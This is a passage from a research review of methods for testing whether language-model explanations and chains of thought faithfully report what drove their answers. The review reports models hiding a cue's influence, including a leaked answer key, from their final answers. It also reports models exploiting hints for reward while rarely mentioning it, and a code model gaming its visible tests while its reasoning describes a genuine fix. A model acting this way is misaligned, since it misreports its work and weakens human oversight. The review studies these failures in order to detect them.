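If the probabilities of three answers move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0) / 2, or 0.3. A language model then checks whether either rationale mentions the object. The final score is the correlation between the shift and the mention (1 for yes, 0 for no). A rationale that always lists every object earns no credit, because its mentions don't vary with the shift.

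When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the average correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other. When they reasoned first, it was only 0.20 and 0.13. Every model had a higher correlation on both datasets when it answered first. A rationale written after the answer can still describe what influenced the answer, even though the rationale itself could not have influenced it.

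A control experiment suggests another reason for the difference. The researchers asked the image editor to reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything, then tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the reproductions.

| Order | Average shift, nothing removed | Average shift, object removed | Answers changed, nothing removed (%) | Answers changed, object removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explain | 0.035 | 0.096 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
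| Reason, then answer | 0.079 | 0.138 | 8.0 | 13.8 |

Removing the object added about 0.06 to the shift, whether the model reasoned first or explained afterwards. But the answers were less stable when the model reasoned first, and the number that changed with nothing removed was more than half the number that changed with the object removed. Such random changes weaken a correlation even if the rationales mention the right objects. Some of the apparent advantage of explaining afterwards may therefore come from noise in the reasoning-first answers, though a control on one model cannot show how much.

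The older yes-or-no version of the test was almost useless here. A rationale fails that version only if the top answer changes and the rationale doesn't mention the object. Since most answers didn't change, every model scored between 0.86 and 0.96.

### Supplying a missing fact

Some rationales suggest a way to test them. If a model says it rejected a candidate because the candidate's profile lacks a date of death, a tester can add one and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with questions that offer several candidates, each with a short profile. The model chose a candidate, named one it had ruled out, and said what was missing from the rejected candidate's profile.

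Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given a list of six films and asked whether the director of *The Hole* or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length had no effect.

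The stated reason seems to have been faithful, but it was a bad one. The question was not about *The Hole in the Wall*, so no date of death could have made it the right answer. This case is a real example of the top right cell.

Such switches were uncommon. The table shows the number of items where only one of the two added sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant.

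| Models and options | Items compared (about) | Only the named fact worked | Only the irrelevant sentence worked | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three models, four options | 380 | 25 | 7 | 0.02 |
| Three other models, four options | 310 | 10 | 6 | 1.00 |
| First three models, six options | 550 | 32 | 15 | 0.15 |

The named fact did better in all three runs, but only by a net 1 to 5% of items, and only one of the differences was significant. That result weakened when Rastogi looked only at the items whose two sentences were closest in fluency.

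The effect of the irrelevant sentence also depended on where Rastogi added it. With six options, it changed the model's choice on 36 items only when he added it to the rejected candidate, and on 9 only when he added it to a candidate the model had not mentioned. A rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so almost any change may tip the choice. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of those switches would have looked like evidence of faithfulness.

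If adding the named fact changes the choice more than the control does, the model is sensitive to the kind of fact it named. This doesn't show that the missing fact caused the original rejection, because asking again produces a new decision. If the choice stays the same, the stated reason may still have been genuine, since a candidate can have more than one fault.

Rastogi's results also depended on how accurately the program identified the models' choices. An early version recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17% of the responses where this could be checked. With that version, six of the twelve comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

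### Truncating or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depended on its chain of thought by changing the chain of thought, rather than the question as in the tests described so far. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

One test is to cut the chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and have the model answer from what remains. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of five sentences, the other four probably made no difference. Another test is to replace one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes.

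In one question, for example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. It had evidently used the text, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was.

The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning.

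| Questions | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Relying on the reasoning did not always improve accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have replaced almost as many correct answers with wrong ones as it fixed.

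If cutting or corrupting the text changes the answer, the model was using the text, not just writing it to justify an answer it had already chosen. The text may still leave out other influences, and Lanham and colleagues checked two ways this could happen. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from more time to compute. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy nearly unchanged, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words.

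An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have needed a correct rationale to reach it. A model that knows 91 equals 7 times 13 will answer "not prime" even if the tester deletes rationale A or changes 13 to 12. Rationale A could still be a true account of what the model knew and used. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful.

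This affects their best-known result, that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The larger model could answer more questions without writing anything down, so it needed the text less. The result shows that it depended less on its stated reasoning, but not that the reasoning was false. These models also wrote only four sentences on average, so the figures may not apply to current reasoning models.

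### Removing knowledge from the model

Deleting "7 times 13" from the page does not delete it from the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that tests which edit the text can therefore measure only whether the answer is consistent with the text. They credit the objection to an earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). Their own test changes the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned:

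1. The model writes a chain of thought, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, further training makes the model less likely to produce that sentence.
3. The altered model answers the original question without writing any reasoning.
4. If the answer differs from the original model's, that sentence counts as faithful.

The whole chain of thought passes if at least one sentence does. A finer score is the probability of the original answer before unlearning minus its probability after. If unlearning a sentence lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the sentence scores 0.6.

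The method works only if it removes one piece of knowledge without damaging the rest. For LLaMA-3-8B on a set of school science questions, unlearning a sentence reduced that sentence's probability by 43% on average. The model still gave the same answers to 98.3% of other questions from the set, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 63.9 to 63.8. This damage is small but not negligible, because if unlearning changed 1.7% of answers at random, a five-sentence chain of thought would have about an 8% chance of passing by accident.

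Tutek and colleagues report that, across four small models and four sets of questions, making a model unlearn a key step in its reasoning frequently changed its answer. After unlearning, the models' new chains of thought also supported different answers, which suggests that more than the wording had changed. People did not find the steps that mattered most in this test especially plausible, so asking readers which steps look important would not have identified them.

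A changed answer is fairly strong evidence that the knowledge in a step helped produce the original answer, provided the rest of the model is intact. An unchanged answer could mean that unlearning failed, that the model had another way to reach the answer, or that the rationale was unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. But the test can also overstate faithfulness, since a rationale with one relevant sentence and nine invented ones would pass.

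The altered model answers without reasoning, so the unlearning test applies only to questions where a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Truncation is least informative on those questions and better suited to problems that a model can solve only by writing out its working, so the two tests complement each other.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses unlearning to re-examine rationales that a cue test had classed as unfaithful. If weakening a stated step changes the cued answer, that step contributed to the answer, even though the rationale never mentioned the cue. The paper therefore argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. "Incomplete" may be a fairer description of such a rationale, because it leaves out the cue.

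### Predicting the model's other answers

A faithful rationale should also help someone predict the model's answers. If a model's stated reason for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an early version of this test, in which people try to reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation.

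Mayne and colleagues used five language models as the observers. Each observer saw a question, the tested model's answer, and a related question that differed in one or two details. It predicted the tested model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers tested 18 models using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

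Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0% means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored highest. Its explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 percentage points out of a possible 29.6, or 36.5%. The table gives results for five other models. An explanation counts as highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

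| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but above a modest size, stronger models did no better than weaker ones. Part of the remaining error came from models answering inconsistently, which no explanation could have predicted. For Gemma 3 27B, a perfect observer could have reached a gain of 91%, so inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

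The gain also depends on the observers, so the range of 11.0% to 36.5% partly reflects which ones were chosen. Calculated from the published accuracies, the gain is about 23% for the two strongest observers and 33% to 36% for the other three. The weaker observers often expected an answer to change when it did not, and explanations reduced that error. The stronger observers made it less often even without explanations.

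An explanation can be informative without reporting anything about the model's own reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) raises a similar problem for models that explain human choices. A system that predicts choices well and then adds a persuasive story can look like one that explains them, so evidence that a system explains choices has to rule out this possibility.

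As a suitable control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3) that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is reasonable, but the substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so the measure mostly reflects information that a capable outsider could also supply.

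The average can also hide serious failures. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. The average gain on these dilemmas was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

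An explanation can improve predictions considerably and still leave out a real influence. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease mainly from age and chest pain, gives a little weight to sex, and mentions only age and chest pain. If the explanation raises an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's diagnoses from 80% to 92%, it removes 60% of the observer's errors, a far larger gain than any model achieved in the study. The remaining errors could all come from the patient's sex, and someone checking the model for sex bias would find no sign of it in the explanation.

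## How reliable measured faithfulness is

In a cue test, a person or program must decide whether each rationale acknowledges the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 chains of thought, all from cases in which a model had switched to the cued answer. The measured acknowledgement rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%.

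### One set of rationales, three rates

The chains of thought come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. For any one question, all the cues pointed to the same wrong option:

- Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes that this option is right.
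- Consistency: the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
- Metadata: tags in the prompt list this option as the answer key.
- Grader: the automatic grading system expects this option.
- Unethical: someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key.
- Visual pattern: this option always comes first.

Some models were much easier to sway than others. Averaged across the cues, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the cued answer in 20.2% of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6%. The 10,276 cases come from five of the cues and exclude the visual pattern, because it produced only 186 switches and contains no text to acknowledge.

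The first classifier, which gave a rate of 74.4%, looks for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and counts any match as an acknowledgement. The second, which gave 82.6%, starts with the same patterns, then uses a panel of three language models to check the rationales that had no match. The third, which gave 69.7%, is a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The judge and the panel had to decide whether the answer depended on the cue, so they did not count a passing mention.

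Suppose a chain of thought notes that the professor suggested B, then says that an analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the chain of thought presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Sonnet seems right if the question is whether the model admitted the influence. The model chose a different answer without the cue, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. But a reader can still learn from the chain of thought that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, which may be all that someone monitoring the model needs.

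The table compares the second classifier with Sonnet. (It leaves out the first because the rates published for individual cues average about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%.)

| Cue | Cases | Patterns plus panel (%) | Sonnet (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 0.36 |
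| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 0.35 |

Models acknowledge a professor's opinion more often than any other cue according to the second classifier, but less often than any cue except consistency according to Sonnet.

The low kappa of 0.06 between the two classifiers on sycophancy cues reflects a stricter standard that Sonnet applies quite consistently. In 883 cases only the other classifier found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Sonnet did. A kappa this low would usually suggest that the classifiers agree hardly more than by chance. But because the other classifier accepts 97% of the cases and Sonnet accepts 54%, kappa could not exceed about 0.064 even if the other classifier accepted every case that Sonnet did.

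The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful.

| Model | Patterns plus panel (%) | Rank | Sonnet (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 2 | 89.9 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 5 | 84.9 | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9 | 9 | 81.0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 4 | 74.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 1 | 68.3 | 7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 12 | 39.7 | 12 |

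Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first to seventh largely because of the sycophancy cue, which involves a professor. By Sonnet's classification, Qwen acknowledged 96.4% of the grader cues that swayed it, but only 24.2% of the sycophancy cues. Overall rates also depend on which cues sway a model. A model that ignores professors but follows leaked answer keys can have a higher overall rate because models usually acknowledge using the keys, so comparing models cue by cue is fairer.

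Comparisons between studies are harder still. Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, about half of Sonnet's 74.8%. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit cues in the newer study, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No experiment has separated these effects, so the gap is weak evidence about whether the model improved.

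Young had no human labels and does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct. People could fairly easily settle whether a text mentions a professor, but human labels would help less with whether the answer depended on the professor, because no one can tell that from the text.

Measured faithfulness also depends on which part of the output is checked. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that the models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. That is possible, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning even when nothing is being suppressed. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will rarely learn about the cue.

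Larger models were not clearly more faithful. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, had faithfulness rates of 56.3% and 81.0%, as judged by Sonnet. The number of active parameters explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

### Differences between runs

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations vary from one run to the next. It also points out that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's prediction. A tester who adds a cue may therefore be measuring the model's sensitivity to wording instead of the influence of the cue's content.

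This objection applies to Young's data, because each case compares a single run without the cue to a single run with it. Young set the models to choose the most probable word each time, which reduces random variation but doesn't always eliminate it.

The visual pattern gives a rough idea of how much chance switches could matter. It moved answers to the target option in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%), and some of those switches were presumably chance. If chance alone produced 186 switches for each cue, it would account for 29% of the 650 consistency cases but only 6% of the 3,232 unethical ones. Even if none of those 186 consistency cases included an acknowledgement, removing them would raise Sonnet's rate only from 35.5% to about 50%. Chance could therefore explain part of the low acknowledgement rate for consistency cues, but not most of it.

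Herrewijnen and colleagues say that tests which alter the input are unsuitable for language models. That seems too strong, because repeated runs can show whether adding a cue shifts the answers by more than chance.

### Why different tests disagree

Even with perfect classifiers and no noise, a rationale could pass a cue test and fail a truncation test, or the reverse. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely differing results. They objected that the tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and Tutek and colleagues took up this objection. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but a model could be self-consistent without being faithful if it used one process to choose an answer and another to explain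 it.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, measures how closely the contributions of the question's words to the answer match their contributions to the explanation. Each contribution is a Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a word to different combinations of the others. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.2 with neither of two words present, 0.5 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second, and 0.9 with both. Adding the first word raises the probability by 0.3 when the second is absent and by 0.5 when it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The second word's value, calculated the same way, is 0.3.

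Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP is a small step towards measuring faithfulness. For example, a model asked "Is 91 prime?" could remember the answer, make up a calculation to explain it, and still have a high CC-SHAP score, because the words "91" and "prime" matter to any sensible answer and any sensible explanation.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three requirements:

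- Sufficiency: the chain of thought contains enough information to determine the answer.
- Completeness: given the chain of thought, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

One of their metrics for necessity, KL-Nec, compares the model's probabilities for each answer when it can see its chain of thought (p) with its probabilities when it cannot (q):

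KL-Nec = the sum of p × ln(p / q) over the possible answers

If a model gives "not prime" a probability of 0.9 with the chain of thought and 0.5 without it, KL-Nec is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. If hiding the chain of thought doesn't change the probabilities, KL-Nec is 0.

Jia and colleagues checked their metrics on two models, using cases in which a cue had changed the answer. Language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so Qwen3-8B counted as more faithful. Metrics based on the answer's uncertainty and on its sensitivity to small changes in the text gave the same ranking, but KL-Nec gave the opposite one. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own.

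KL-Nec may have measured necessity correctly, though. A model that openly follows a professor's suggestion can also follow it without writing anything, because the suggestion is still in the prompt. Hiding the chain of thought would then change little, and KL-Nec would be low no matter how honest the rationale was. The "right" order was based on whether models mentioned the cue, not on whether they needed their reasoning. With only two models, a random ranking would also have a 50% chance of being right, so the other metrics' success is weak evidence for them.

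*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a general account of such conflicts. It studies explanations that select or score parts of the input, not written rationales. Two common criteria for selected words are sufficiency (how much confidence the model keeps if it sees only those words) and comprehensiveness (how much it loses if they are removed).

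In an invented example, a program is 95% confident that "Superb, excellent and not dull" is a positive review. One explanation highlights "superb" and another highlights "not".

| Highlighted word | Confidence with only that word (%) | Confidence without that word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 93 | 92 |
| "not" | 40 | 75 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it is almost enough by itself to produce the model's prediction, while "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it changes the prediction more. Neither criterion is wrong, because highlighting a word doesn't show whether it was enough for the prediction or needed for it.

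Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, and that the purpose of the explanation should. They discuss notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who wants to correct an error and a regulator looking for discrimination need to know different things. The same reasoning plausibly applies to written rationales, so a tester should first decide what claim about the model the rationale contains, then choose a test of that claim.

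### Is silence about a cue unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a cue changes a model's answer but the rationale doesn't mention the cue. Zaman and Srivastava re-examined such rationales in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and regard many of them as incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected the result. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may not recognise some cues, in which case one should not expect it to report them.

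Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the rationales failed the cue test in every setting, but many of those passed other tests. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For the smallest model, at least half of the rationales that could be assessed had at least one step that mattered, according to the unlearning test. They also report that part of a cue's influence passed through chains of thought that never mentioned the cue.

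The earlier example of a professor who thinks 91 is prime shows how that can happen. The model wrote that no small number divides 91. The cue may have led it to stop checking before it reached 7 and then to answer "prime" because of what it had written. Alternatively, the model may have copied the professor's answer without using the sentence about divisors. The rationale fails the cue test in both cases, although in the first it reports a step that the model used.

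Zaman and Srivastava's other argument uses repeated sampling. If a rationale omits the cue only because it is brief, they reason, some of the model's other attempts should mention it. They estimate the probability that at least one of k attempts does so:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the cued answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For the professor cue, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5.

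A figure of 0.9 over 16 attempts is possible even if a single rationale rarely mentions the cue. If every attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning it, a chance of only 13% would be enough, and someone who read one rationale would find no mention of the cue 87% of the time. Extra attempts made little difference for cues in metadata tags or marked with black squares. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, failure to mention those cues looks more like real unfaithfulness.

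The argument for treating a rationale as unfaithful when it doesn't mention a cue is that, although all explanations omit details, this one omits the detail that changed the answer. Jia and colleagues' completeness requirement makes this precise. If knowing the cue still helps someone predict the answer after they have read the chain of thought, some of the cue's influence bypassed the chain of thought, which is therefore not a full account of how the model reached its answer. The omission is most serious when the cue is something like a stolen answer key, because a person overseeing the model would want to know that the model had used it.

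However, a rationale can meet this requirement without mentioning the cue. In the version where the model stops checking too early, the written steps fully determine the answer, so knowing about the professor adds nothing. Omitting the cue therefore does not prove that the stated reasoning was fake. But the omission still fails a reader who needed to know about the cue, and calling the rationale "incomplete" does not make that failure less serious. A statement in the rationale that the model reached the cued answer independently is probably false if the model reliably answers differently without the cue.

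### Readers can be persuaded by wrong explanations

Asking people which explanations they trust would not settle these disputes, because they can find an explanation convincing even when the answer is wrong. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 pairs of common-sense questions and answers. Rationales written by language models shifted these ratings and could make implausible answers seem more plausible, even though people might be expected to rely on their own judgement for everyday questions.

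The size of the effect on decisions is less certain. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, along with a model's answers. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

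| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 54 |
| Full chain of thought | 75 | 54 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66 | 51 |
| Argument for the answer | 74 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

People who saw either a one-sided explanation or a full chain of thought accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so their approval was poor evidence that an answer was right. Palod and colleagues conclude that both make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, an increase well within chance for groups of this size. The full chain of thought did not raise acceptance of wrong answers at all.

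Other studies also give mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its predictions. Explanations also led them to agree with more of its right answers. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains most of the information needed to check an argument, whereas a physics problem may require knowledge the reader lacks.

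People seem much better at telling accurate assistants from wrong ones when they get feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed questions with a model that researchers had told which answer to defend. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The model was defending assigned answers rather than explaining its own, but the results show that a persuasive conversation is weak evidence that the speaker is right.

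People's approval of an explanation depends partly on its quality. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored rationales on 12 attributes and tested which scores best predicted people's preferences. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors. Faithfulness was among the top five in only one of eight analyses, which is unsurprising because readers cannot see whether a rationale is faithful. Approval therefore mostly measures plausibility, along with some soundness, and a developer who trains a model to win approval rewards that same combination.

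### What training on explanation grades may do

Rewarding good explanations can improve reasoning, as it did for the rubric-trained mathematics model and the models rewarded for matching experts' reasons. But grades measure quality imperfectly, and a model can also raise its grade by writing what the grader likes. Wang and colleagues saw a version of this when they rewarded only the model's reasons and its verdicts stopped matching those reasons.

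Faithfulness is especially vulnerable to this problem because the usual measure depends on the wording of the rationale. Zaman and Srivastava warn that cue tests could encourage developers to train models to mention cues instead of reporting what influenced them. A model trained that way might mention every cue, including those it ignored. Its acknowledgement rate would rise to nearly 100%, but readers could not tell from its rationales which cues had mattered.

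Leaving explanations ungraded removes that pressure but does not make them faithful, because rewarding only the outcome does not train a model to disclose a shortcut that works. According to *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Jia and colleagues try a third approach, which keeps the reward for the outcome but changes how the model learns from it. In one version, the part of the model that produces the answer has no direct access to the prompt during each training update, so it has to learn from the chain of thought. In one of their tasks, repairing faulty code, a model can cheat by storing the visible tests' expected outputs in a table while its chain of thought describes a genuine search for the bug. They report that their methods made such cheating more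 visible in the chain of thought.

The models had only 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the methods may work differently on larger ones. Some of the metrics that improved also measure how much the answer depends directly on the prompt, which is close to what the training suppresses. The change in what the models wrote about their cheating is better evidence, because the training did not reward them for mentioning it.

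Whatever the training method, testers can check whether a model's mentions of a cue depend on the cue's influence, as in the test that removed objects from pictures, by including cues that did not change the answer. If a model credits the cue in 95% of the cases where it changed the answer and in 90% of the cases where it did not, the acknowledgement is almost no evidence that the cue had an influence. It would be strong evidence if the second figure were 5%.
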